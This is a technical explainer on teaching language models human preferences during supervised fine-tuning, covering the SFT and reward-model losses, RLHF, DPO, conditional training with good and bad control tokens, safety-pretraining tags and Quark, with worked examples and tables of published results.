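# Teaching language models human preferences during supervised fine-tuning: input tokens and added loss terms

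## What supervised fine-tuning learns and where a preference can enter

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step in turning a pretrained language model into an assistant. A developer collects prompts with example answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers. If annotators judge one of two answers to a prompt to be better, a developer using plain SFT can act on that judgment only by discarding the worse answer, because the training signal consists entirely of text to imitate.

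The best-known way to use such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate and more expensive phase of training that follows SFT. Two families of methods don't need this phase. One writes the judgment into the model's input, as a token, a score or a sentence describing the quality of the answer that follows. The other adds a term to the training loss that makes worse answers less likely.

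### Next-token prediction and the SFT loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write an answer, it draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and on the tokens before it. SFT adjusts the model's weights to make the example answer more probable. In practice it minimises the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum over the token positions t:

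L_SFT = −log p(y | x) = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

This is the cross-entropy loss. As Lambert (2025) explains in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is the same loss as in pretraining, with different data. The one practical change is that prompt tokens do not count towards the loss, so the model learns to write answers and not user questions. During training, the model always conditions on the example's own earlier tokens and never on tokens it has generated itself, which is known as teacher forcing.

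Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the example answer is "It is Canberra." The answer has four tokens, including the full stop, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9. The whole answer then has probability 0.072, and the loss is −ln 0.072, or about 2.63. "Canberra" contributes 1.61 of that. If training raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the loss drops to 1.53.

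The loss depends only on the probabilities of the tokens in the example answer, so it is the same however the other 0.8 of probability at the third position is divided. It is 2.63 whether "Sydney" has a probability of 0.5 or only 0.01, with the rest on harmless words such as "the", which could begin "the city of Canberra". Training pushes "Sydney" down as a side effect, because probabilities must sum to one. But the gradient lowers the score of every competing token in proportion to its current probability, whether that token begins a mistake or a good paraphrase. This indirect pressure is also unreliable across whole answers, because rejected answers can become more likely during SFT, an observation behind the ORPO method discussed later.

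If the training data are of mixed quality, a model that fits them perfectly would reproduce good and bad answers as often as they appear in the data. This is because, as Lambert shows, minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence from the distribution of the training data to that of the model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers about the subject.

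The obvious remedy is to fine-tune only on good answers, and it often works well. But Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) object in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that imitating preferred outputs may not stop a model from producing the ones people dislike. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) argue more narrowly in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that SFT can teach factual reliability or safety if the examples represent them well enough, but that it does not directly optimise such qualities of a whole response.

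### Preference pairs and reward models

The standard record of a judgment is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. People find it easier to compare answers than to write good ones or grade them on an absolute scale. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labellers to pick the best of four texts because they had struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. The choices were still noisy. When the researchers labelled the same items themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

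A reward model turns comparisons into a score for any answer. It is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number, r(x, y). To train it, developers assume that the probability of a person choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores, an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

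The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

L_RM = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected answer scores 1, the predicted probability of the human choice is σ(2 − 1), about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Reversing the scores raises the loss to 1.31. Unlike the SFT loss, this loss depends on the rejected answer as well as the chosen one.

### RLHF and the KL penalty

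RLHF has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on demonstrations, then collect comparisons and train a reward model on them. In the third stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change the model. OpenAI's InstructGPT made this three-stage method famous. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

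A reward model is only reliable on text that resembles what it saw in training, and an optimiser left to itself will find odd text that scores well. The third stage therefore includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy from the end of the SFT stage. Writing π for the model in training, π_ref for the reference model and β for the strength of the penalty, the objective is to maximise

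E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref )

on answers y that the model itself samples. For a single answer, this amounts to subtracting β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) from its reward. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times likelier than under the reference model loses 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty besides keeping the model where its reward scores are valid. It preserves variety, and in their style tasks it kept the text coherent and on topic, which the labellers had not been judging.

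Early results were good. With 5,000 human comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to continue stories in a positive tone, and people preferred its continuations to the untuned model's 88% of the time. Researchers looked for alternatives because the training setup was complex and needed a lot of memory and time. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) counts at least four models in use during the PPO stage: the model being trained, the frozen reference model, the frozen reward model, and a "critic" that estimates the reward an answer will eventually earn. The critic is also trained, so it needs memory for its updates as well as its weights. The same paper leaves PPO with full fine-tuning out of its experiments because of the "extreme cost". Generating new answers throughout training also takes time.

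The other complaint is that PPO is hard to tune. Jiang and colleagues describe it as highly dependent on its hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training), with a risk of unstable runs. Ziegler and colleagues had already found that runs differing only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different distances from the original model, and for some experiments they had to adjust β continually to hold that distance steady.

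### Direct preference optimization

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed that much of this machinery was unnecessary. Their starting point is that the KL-penalised objective has a known best solution. For any reward r, the optimal model is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). The constant is far too expensive to compute, since it runs over all possible answers. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there the constant cancels. The reward model's loss then becomes a loss on the language model itself, which is the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss:

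L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the chosen answer doubles in probability and the rejected one halves, then with β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger weight when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the model could degenerate, so any method that simply lowers the probability of bad text may carry the same risk.

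DPO needs no separate reward model, no critic and no sampling during training. It does need the reference model, but a developer can compute that model's probabilities once and store them, which Lambert says halves peak memory. This removes most of the computing burden that once led people to look for alternatives to RLHF, so a developer considering a label in the prompt or an extra loss term now has to compare it with DPO as well as PPO.

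### A label in the input

One way to bring preferences into SFT is to attach a label c to every training example and leave the loss as it was. Training maximises

log p(y | x, c)

over answers of all qualities, each with its own label. At use, the developer supplies the label for the best quality, c⁺, and samples from p(y | x, c⁺). This is conditional SFT. Jiang and colleagues give it this general form, with c as a piece of text in the input. When c is a single special symbol, it goes by the name of control token.

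Bad answers are useful here, because the model learns to produce them under a different label. Bayes' rule shows what a perfectly fitted model would do:

p(y | x, c) = p(y | x) · p(c | x, y) / p(c | x)

Conditioning on a label takes the distribution that plain SFT would learn and reweights each answer by how likely it was to receive that label. Suppose 30% of the answers to a prompt in the data are careful and 70% are sloppy, and annotators mark 90% of the careful answers and 20% of the sloppy ones as good. Plain SFT yields careful answers 30% of the time. Conditioning on "good" raises this to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 66%, and perfect labels would raise it to 100%. The gain therefore depends on label accuracy and comes from reweighting the kinds of answer already in the data. A real model may also make poor use of the label, since the loss doesn't compare its behaviour under "good" with its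 behaviour under "bad".

One labeled answer per prompt is enough, and the label can be a yes-or-no mark, a numerical score, a written criticism or the name of the source. Preference pairs also work if the chosen answer is labeled good and the rejected one bad, but this conversion loses information because a rejected answer may be decent and only worse than the one it was compared with.

### An extra term in the loss

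The alternative is to keep the prompt unchanged and extend the objective:

L = L_SFT + λ · L_pref

L_SFT is the usual imitation loss, typically on the chosen answer. L_pref lowers the probability of worse answers or ranks them below better ones, and λ sets its weight. When λ is zero, this is plain SFT. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls this joint training because it merges the imitation and preference stages.

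A simple preference term is the hinge loss, which is zero once the chosen answer leads the rejected one by a set margin:

L_pref = max( 0, 1 − log p(y⁺ | x) + log p(y⁻ | x) )

In the earlier Australian example, let the rejected answer be "It is Sydney." If "Sydney" has probability 0.5 and the other tokens are as before, the rejected answer has probability 0.18, more than twice that of the correct one. The hinge loss is then 1 + 2.63 − 1.71, about 1.92. If "Sydney" has probability 0.01, the correct answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by more than the margin, so the hinge loss is zero. The SFT loss is 2.63 in both cases, so only the added term distinguishes them.

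The imitation term is still needed because a model can widen the gap between two answers by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Lambert reports that this happens with DPO. One remedy he describes is to add the chosen answer's negative log-likelihood to the DPO loss, which gives a sum of the same form as the one above. L_SFT keeps the chosen answer probable, while L_pref makes it more probable than the rejected one. λ must also be tuned, since too small a value changes little and too large a value lets the push against bad text dominate.

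Unlike a label, most preference terms also require a worse answer to the same prompt or a ranking of several answers, so they can't be used with a dataset that has only one graded answer per prompt. The exceptions are terms that act directly on text someone has marked as unwanted, such as a repeated phrase, and don't need a better answer for comparison.

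## Two control tokens, good and bad: conditional training

The simplest quality label is a single token meaning "good" or "bad". Language models could follow other kinds of labels before anyone used labels for quality. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on text in which every sequence began with a "control code" naming its source, such as Wikipedia or Amazon's product reviews. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a spider under the horror code and a four-star product review under the reviews code. Users could also add a star rating to the reviews code. With five stars the model praised a hair product, and with one star it complained about a flimsy case. The stars record the reviewer's opinion of the product, not the quality of the review, so they only resemble a quality label. Keskar and colleagues took all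 their codes from structure the text already had.

The idea of asking for a good result came from reinforcement learning. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a model on fixed recordings of agents playing games and controlling simulated robots, often badly. Before each action in a recording, they inserted the total reward the agent went on to collect from that point. The model learned to predict the action by ordinary supervised training. To use the model, they entered a high target reward, let it act, and subtracted each reward it earned from the target. Across nine datasets of simulated walking and running, where 100 is expert level, the model averaged 74.7. Plain imitation of the same recordings averaged 46.4, and conservative Q-learning, a strong reinforcement learning method for fixed data, averaged 63.9.

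Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) combined the two ideas in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* and called the result conditional training. They applied it mainly to pretraining, but also measured how much of the benefit is lost when the labels are introduced late, which is more relevant to SFT.

### The procedure

Korbak and colleagues split raw documents into segments (sentences for prose, lines for code) and scored each segment automatically. They put a "good" token before each segment whose score reached a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest, then trained on all of it with the usual next-token loss. To generate text, they gave the model the good token and set the probability of both control tokens to zero so that neither could appear in the output. For code, they instead let the model write a good token before each new line and deleted these tokens afterwards.

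Labelling each segment worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. The researchers also left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's general ability and barely worsened its behaviour. A sentence counted as bad if the toxicity classifier gave it more than a 0.00056 probability of being toxic, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance was enough. For personal data, a single detected item was enough.

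### What the good token does

With "good" as the label, the earlier formula from Bayes' rule for a perfectly fitted model becomes

p(y | x, good) = p(y | x) · p(good | x, y) / p(good | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so conditioning on the good token multiplies each answer's ordinary probability by its chance of earning the label and then rescales the results. Korbak's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes conditional training this way, with the ordinary distribution of text as the prior and the scorer as the evidence.

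Suppose the data contain three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Probability in the data | Chance of "good" | Product | Probability after the good token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

The products add up to 0.43, the chance that an answer drawn without a label counts as good. After the good token, that chance rises to 0.23 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.42 × 0.9, or about 0.60. The model still writes A, the worst answer, almost a quarter of the time, whereas always writing C would raise the chance to 0.9.

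The size of the gain has a simple formula. If g is an answer's chance of earning the good label, conditioning raises the average of g from E[g] to

E[g²] / E[g] = E[g] + Var(g) / E[g]

In the example this is 0.43 + 0.072 / 0.43, again about 0.60. The improvement comes entirely from the variance, which measures how much the answers in the data differ in quality, so the token would change nothing if all three answers had the same chance of being good.

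In RLHF, the best solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r / β). If the reference model is the distribution of the data and the reward r is log g, the multiplier is g^(1/β). With β at 1, the result is exactly the conditional distribution in the table. With β at 0.5, the multiplier is g², the three probabilities become 0.08, 0.29 and 0.63, and the average rises to 0.73. As β approaches zero, the probability of C approaches 1. A developer using reinforcement learning can therefore set β to choose how strongly training favours high reward, while a two-token label fixes the strength at β = 1.

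That is less of a drawback than it may seem. Korbak points out in the thesis that a model that maximises reward with no penalty puts all its probability on the top-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Such a model would be undesirable because it could write only one thing.

In the 2023 experiments, a fixed rule assigned the labels, so each sentence's probability of being good was either 0 or 1. Conditioning on "good" should then remove the bad sentences and keep the others in their original proportions. A model trained only on the good sentences would learn much the same distribution. Any advantage of labelling over filtering must therefore come from the effect of training the network on the bad text as well, which Bayes' rule doesn't account for.

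### Labels compared with filtering and changes to the loss

Korbak and colleagues trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal data such as names and email addresses, and writing Python that follows PEP 8, the language's style guide. They generated 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the same program that had scored the training data for that task. As a rough measure of general ability, they estimated how much each model's distribution differed from that of a much larger model, GPT-3 for prose and Codex for code.

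"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compared conditional training with four alternatives. Filtering dropped the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the rest until the token count matched that of the other methods. Unlikelihood training lowered the probability of the tokens in bad segments. Reward-weighted regression gave high-scoring segments more weight in the loss. The fourth method, a variant of reward-weighted regression, subtracted a predicted score from the actual score before computing the weight.

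The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after standard training and 0.0011 after conditional training, a thirteenfold reduction. Conditional training was also the only method that no other method beat on both behaviour and ability at once in any of the three tasks. Filtering came close and produced the best Python style, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on the personal data and Python tasks. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity considerably but helped only slightly on the other two tasks. The two weighted losses improved behaviour little and reduced ability significantly.

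The labels did little harm to performance on language tasks. After further training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the model with toxicity labels averaged 71.4 and the one with personal-data labels averaged 72.5, compared with 72.1 for the standard model. But on HumanEval, a coding test that checks whether generated programs work, filtering and both weighted losses equalled or beat conditional training.

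The same classifier labelled the training data and graded the output, so these scores measure only how well a model satisfies that classifier. Despite the paper's title, no one asked people which samples they preferred.

The researchers also attacked the models with prompts that InstructGPT wrote to provoke bad output. They ran ten rounds, each building on the most successful prompts so far. Averaged over all the prompts, conditional training and filtering resisted these attacks well, although no model's score had levelled off by the tenth round. The most successful toxicity prompt drew an average score of 0.96 from the standard model and only 0.16 from the conditional one. On personal data, the conditional model did worse in the worst case. A prompt consisting of a list of email addresses drew 0.058 from it, while the most successful prompt against the standard model drew 0.036. Evidently,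 starting with a good token does not always prevent unwanted output when the prompt is full of the same kind of content.

Other work gives stronger support for filtering in some settings. Chen and colleagues trained models to imitate only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of their recordings. Where data were plentiful, this could match or beat the reinforcement learning methods, and their own conditioned model usually did only about as well as the best cut-off. But finding that cut-off required trial runs in the environment, whereas the conditioned model could train on all the recordings.

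Filtering is also the better choice for a developer who wants a model to lack an ability. A model trained with a bad token learns to write bad text, and anyone who can supply the token can request it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from pretraining data as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For their largest models, filtering reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have, and it became more effective as models grew. Labels make more sense when the model should understand the unwanted text but not write it, as with insults.

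### Labels that arrive late

A developer who adds labels during SFT starts from a model already trained on an enormous amount of unlabelled text. Korbak and colleagues simulated this by taking their standard model after 50% and after 90% of the training data and training it on the remainder with labels. They kept the documents in the same order as in the original run, so all the models were trained on the same text. They also retuned the learning rate and batch size for each task and method, so the late runs weren't limited to settings chosen for pretraining.

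The results on personal data, where lower is better, were as follows:

| Part of training with labels | Labelled tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Last 50% | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| Last 10% | about 330 million | 0.0023 |

The paper's discussion of this result gives the length in the bottom row as 3.3 billion tokens, which would be the entire training budget. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the description of the setup gives 300 million, the figure captions give 330 million, and a tenth of the 3.32 billion budget is 332 million. Korbak's thesis repeats the 3.3 billion figure. The paper also describes labelling throughout training as two to three times as effective as the short run, although the two scores differ by a factor of about 1.8.

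Models given labels only late in training also did worse on toxicity and Python style, though the researchers call the gap significant only for toxicity and personal data. The gap was larger under hostile prompts. On personal data, the model trained with labels throughout took ten rounds of these prompts to reach the score that a late-labelled model had after one.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that it is better to teach a model good behaviour from the start than to let it learn bad behaviour and then try to undo it. They may well be right, but their experiment changed two other things along with the timing. The first is the number of labels. A model that gets labels only in the last tenth of training gets a tenth as many, and the researchers themselves say that good behaviour is closely tied to the amount of feedback. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of introducing labels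 late from the effect of having fewer of them.

The second is the control tokens. A trained model has no internal representation for a new token, so the researchers gave each one the average of the existing representations plus a little noise. Behaviour and ability still got noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens after the switch. The short run lasted only about 330 million tokens, so nearly a third of it was spent recovering from the new labels. A developer can avoid this problem by using ordinary words as labels, because the model already has representations for them.

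The trend in the table is still discouraging for SFT, because half or even a tenth of the training budget is far more than fine-tuning normally gets. The instruction-tuning work that Korbak and colleagues cite for comparison used between 0.2% and 1.6%. But the "fine-tuning" data in their experiment were more of the same web text and code, not answers to users' requests, and the models were tiny. The experiment is good evidence that labels work better with more training on them, but weaker evidence about how well a large assistant would respond to labels on a few hundred thousand answers.

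The paper also omits results for reinforcement learning, the comparison many readers would want most. The researchers fine-tuned models with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty, but they mention this only in a footnote and leave out the results because the runs were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is hard to tune, so one team's unsuccessful attempt with 124-million-parameter models does not show that labels are better than RLHF.

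### Later tests in pretraining

Google used the idea in PaLM 2, its main language model of 2023. Korbak and colleagues cite PaLM 2 as follow-up work that got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data, which would mean far less data to label. Little more is known about how Google did this, and *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open pretraining dataset that also reviews how other developers prepared theirs, lists the toxicity tokens among the things Google did not describe in enough detail.

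Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used a bad label without a good one. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and inserted a harmfulness tag at a random 5% of positions in harmful text, but never in safe text. The model learned to expect the tag wherever the text was turning harmful. During generation, they kept several candidate continuations and computed the probability that the tag would come next after each one. They discarded the half with the highest probabilities and continued from the most likely of the rest. In terms of Bayes' rule, Korbak and colleagues sampled from p(y | x, good), whereas this method rejects text using the model's own estimate of p(bad | x, y).

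Maini and colleagues also compared early and late tags. They fine-tuned their models on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training, and then measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The rate was about 8% for the model with tags in pretraining and about 30% for the model with tags only in instruction tuning. Again, the models differed in more than the timing of the tags. The first was also trained on harmful web pages rewritten with explanations, examples of refusals and moral lessons, and its instruction tuning included tags too. The second had standard pretraining. In a separate test, the additional training data alone lowered the success rate from 38.8% to 20.0%, so the fall from 20.0% to about 8% is a fairer estimate of what the tags and the special decoding contributed. Training only on the safest text raised the rate to 43.8%, which fits the view that a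 model needs exposure to bad text to handle it.

Several of the same researchers then tested when to start. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced all the safety interventions, including the tags, at the start of training, after 20% of it or after 60%. Until then, a model read only safe text. With ordinary sampling, which doesn't use the tag, starting after 20% or 60% generally gave the safest models. With tag-based decoding, starting immediately was best before and after instruction tuning and after fine-tuning on mathematics, but later starts did better against an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request.

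Sam and colleagues suggest that the link between the tag and harmful text grows more reliable the longer training reinforces it. They acknowledge that an earlier start also means more safety data, but reply that more data did not consistently make models safer. That reply holds for ordinary sampling. With tag-based decoding, however, the earliest start usually did best and also gave the model the most tags, so the amount of data could still explain the result.

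All these models are small by current standards. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, tested quality labels at a larger scale. A separate language model graded documents for qualities such as expertise and accuracy, and the researchers put one of five labels, from "low" to "high", in front of each document as ordinary text. They pretrained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch, labelling only the documents on mathematics and code. It averaged 48.7 over a set of benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for standard training, and scored 50.2 on the school mathematics test GSM8K, compared with 35.8. In a related experiment that continued the training of an existing model, the gain almost disappeared when the researchers used the model without a label, so the benefit came from requesting high quality rather than from training on labelled text in general.

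Labels helped much less in SFT. On three fine-tuning datasets, they raised the average score by 1.2, 0.8 and 1.7 points, even though the labelled models had also been trained with labels in the preceding stage. Cui and colleagues attribute this to developers choosing SFT examples carefully, which leaves few bad ones. The judge gave many of these examples similar grades, and for these datasets the researchers devised a second procedure in which the judge compares examples in pairs. Their explanation agrees with the variance formula above, since asking for good answers makes little difference when nearly all the answers are about equally good. For labels to matter in SFT, a developer would have to keep some of the mediocre and bad answers that curation normally removes.

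## Reward tokens updated by repeated sampling: Quark

Labels can only favour answers already in the training data. If few of those answers are good, a developer can use the label for good answers to prompt the model for more, score the results and train on them with new labels. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), short for Quantized Reward Konditioning, repeats these steps in a training loop. It conditions on reward like Decision Transformer and uses special tokens like CTRL, but its training data change as the model improves.

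### One round of training

Quark starts with a pretrained model, a set of prompts and a reward function, which can be any program that gives a text a numerical score. Suppose one prompt is "The referee was" and the reward runs from 0 for toxic text to 1 for harmless text. The pretrained model continues with "a complete idiot", which scores 0.15. Quark adds this sample to a pool with the samples for all the other prompts.

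The algorithm then sorts the pool by reward and cuts it into K equal parts, or quantiles. Each quantile has its own new token, from r_1 for the worst to r_K for the best. With K = 5, the cut-offs might be 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.96. "A complete idiot" is in the bottom fifth, so the model trains on it with r_1 in front of the prompt. Training draws equally from all five quantiles. The toxicity experiment had 8,000 training steps and 16 rounds of sampling, one every 500 steps.

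In the next round, the model continues every prompt again with r_5 in front. For the referee prompt it now writes "unsure about the penalty", which scores 0.97. The algorithm adds the new samples to the old ones and sorts the enlarged pool. Because many of the new samples score well, the cut-off for the top fifth might rise from 0.96 to 0.98. The new continuation would then get r_4, although it would have got r_5 one round earlier. A token therefore marks a text's rank in the current pool rather than a fixed level of quality. After training, the developer puts r_5 before every prompt.

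The loss for a sample y with token r_k is

L = −log p(y | x, r_k) + β Σ KL( p_0(· | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)) ‖ p(· | x, r_k, y_1 … y_(t−1)) )

The first term of the loss is conditional SFT. The second is a KL penalty that compares the model with the frozen original, p_0, at every token position t. Suppose that after "The referee was" the original model gives "right" a probability of 0.5, "late" 0.3 and "stupid" 0.2, while the model in training, with the reward token r_5 in front, gives them 0.6, 0.38 and 0.02. The KL divergence is about 0.30. With β at 0.05, the value in the toxicity experiment, the penalty adds 0.015 to the loss. This is small compared with the first term, which adds 0.97 if the next word in the sample is "late".

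Quark's KL penalty also runs in the opposite direction to the one in RLHF. The RLHF penalty averages over text from the model in training, so it mainly discourages text that is unlikely under the reference model. Because Quark averages over the original model's probabilities instead, its penalty mainly discourages the model from assigning low probability to words the original would have used. Apart from a constant, this penalty is the cross-entropy loss with the original model's probabilities as the target, so both terms in Quark's loss train the model by imitation. PPO estimates its penalty from the sampled tokens, whereas Quark computes the divergence exactly and differentiates it, which Lu and colleagues suggest may make optimisation easier.

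### Why repeated rounds strengthen a label

In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, conditioning on "good" multiplied each answer's probability by g, its chance of being good. Suppose the developer now samples from this conditioned model, labels the samples and trains on them alone. If the model fits them perfectly, conditioning on "good" again multiplies each probability by g a second time. The probability of C, the best answer, rises from 0.42 to 0.63, the same value that reinforcement learning gave there with β at 0.5. After n rounds, counting the first, the multiplier is g^n, which is equivalent to a β of 1/n, so the developer can make the label's effect as strong as they want by adding rounds.

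Quark differs from this ideal in several ways. Old samples stay in the pool and the KL penalty pulls the model back, and both slow the process. Ranking makes each round more selective, because a perfectly fitted model given the top token would write like the best 1/K of the pool. If rewards in the pool were spread evenly from 0 to 1, their average would be 0.5, and the average in the top quantile would be 1 − 1/(2K), or 0.75 for two quantiles, 0.90 for five and 0.95 for ten. Raising K therefore strengthens selection, but each increase adds less and leaves fewer examples per token. In the toxicity experiment, raising K reduced toxicity but made the language slightly worse.

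Ranking the whole pool together can make a token reflect the prompt more than the answer, because even the best continuation of a prompt that invites insults may rank low. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) found it crucial to rank samples separately for each prompt when they adapted Quark to summarization in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*.

### Toxicity and sentiment

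Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. The reward came from the Perspective API, a Google service that scores how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. They tested the model on 10,000 nontoxic prompts, sampling 25 continuations of each. "Average maximum toxicity" is the highest toxicity score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to a larger model, GPT-2 XL, and is a rough check on fluency, with lower values better. DExperts, an older method in the comparison, leaves the model unchanged and uses two additional models to adjust its word choices.

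| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.41 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 |

Quark also reduced toxicity on short-story prompts, which it had not trained on. Its average maximum toxicity was 0.193, compared with 0.234 for PPO and 0.572 for the original model.

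Perspective supplied both the reward and the test scores, so the human ratings are an important check. Raters compared pairs of continuations for 100 prompts from each collection. On RealToxicityPrompts, they judged Quark's text less toxic than the original model's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%, with no difference in the rest. Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than every other method, but their results show a tie with PPO on these prompts, where each was judged less toxic in 12% of comparisons. On the story prompts, raters judged Quark less toxic than PPO in 15% of comparisons and more toxic in 8%. They also favored Quark over PPO on fluency in both sets.

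The comparison with older methods is less reliable. Lu and colleagues copied the scores for GPT-2 and DExperts from an earlier paper, and Google retrains Perspective, often without notice. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts prompts for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), the number counted as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676.

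Later scores allow a rough correction. In mid-2023, Deng and Raffel rescored GPT-2 at 0.384 and DExperts at 0.201 in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*. A few months later, Abadal Lloret and colleagues rescored Lu and colleagues' released Quark model at 0.148. On these figures, Quark cuts toxicity by 61%, close to the original 63%, but its lead over DExperts shrinks from 0.118 to 0.053. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close after December 31, 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat the experiment with its original reward.

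For sentiment, the reward was the score from a small classifier trained on film reviews. The results below are percentages of continuations that the same classifier labeled positive.

| Goal and type of prompt | GPT-2 large | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive text, negative prompts | 0.0 | 43.1 | 46.6 |
| Positive text, neutral prompts | 50.0 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Negative text, positive prompts | 99.1 | 32.2 | 27.5 |
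| Negative text, neutral prompts | 50.0 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

Human raters agreed with the direction of these results. When the goal was positive text, they judged Quark's continuation more positive than PPO's in 16% of comparisons and less positive in 6%. When the goal was negative text, they judged Quark's more negative in 37% and less negative in 21%. CTRL produced positive continuations of negative prompts only 18.9% of the time, but this comparison favors Quark because CTRL was never trained against this classifier.

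The results clearly show that Quark can roughly match PPO on these tasks without a critic, but these tables don't establish that it is a better optimiser. The margins are modest, and Lu and colleagues tuned both methods themselves and did not repeat the runs with different random seeds. PPO did better in their next project, *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)* (Lu, Brahman and colleagues, 2023), which trained a small model to adjust the output of a larger one. Average maximum toxicity there was 0.125 with PPO and 0.138 with Quark.

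### Which parts do the work

Lu and colleagues repeated the toxicity experiment with parts of the method changed. They measured diversity as the number of distinct word pairs divided by the length of the text. These scores come from a separate validation set, so the figure for full Quark differs slightly from the one above.

| How the model produces new samples | What it trains on | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Diversity |
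|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the top token (full Quark) | All quantiles | 0.194 | 12.72 | 0.79 |
| After a random token | All quantiles | 0.286 | 12.40 | 0.80 |
| From the original model | All quantiles | 0.291 | 12.53 | 0.78 |
| After the top token | Best quantile only | 0.115 | 21.92 | 0.43 |
| Without tokens | Best quantile only | 0.263 | 14.19 | 0.73 |

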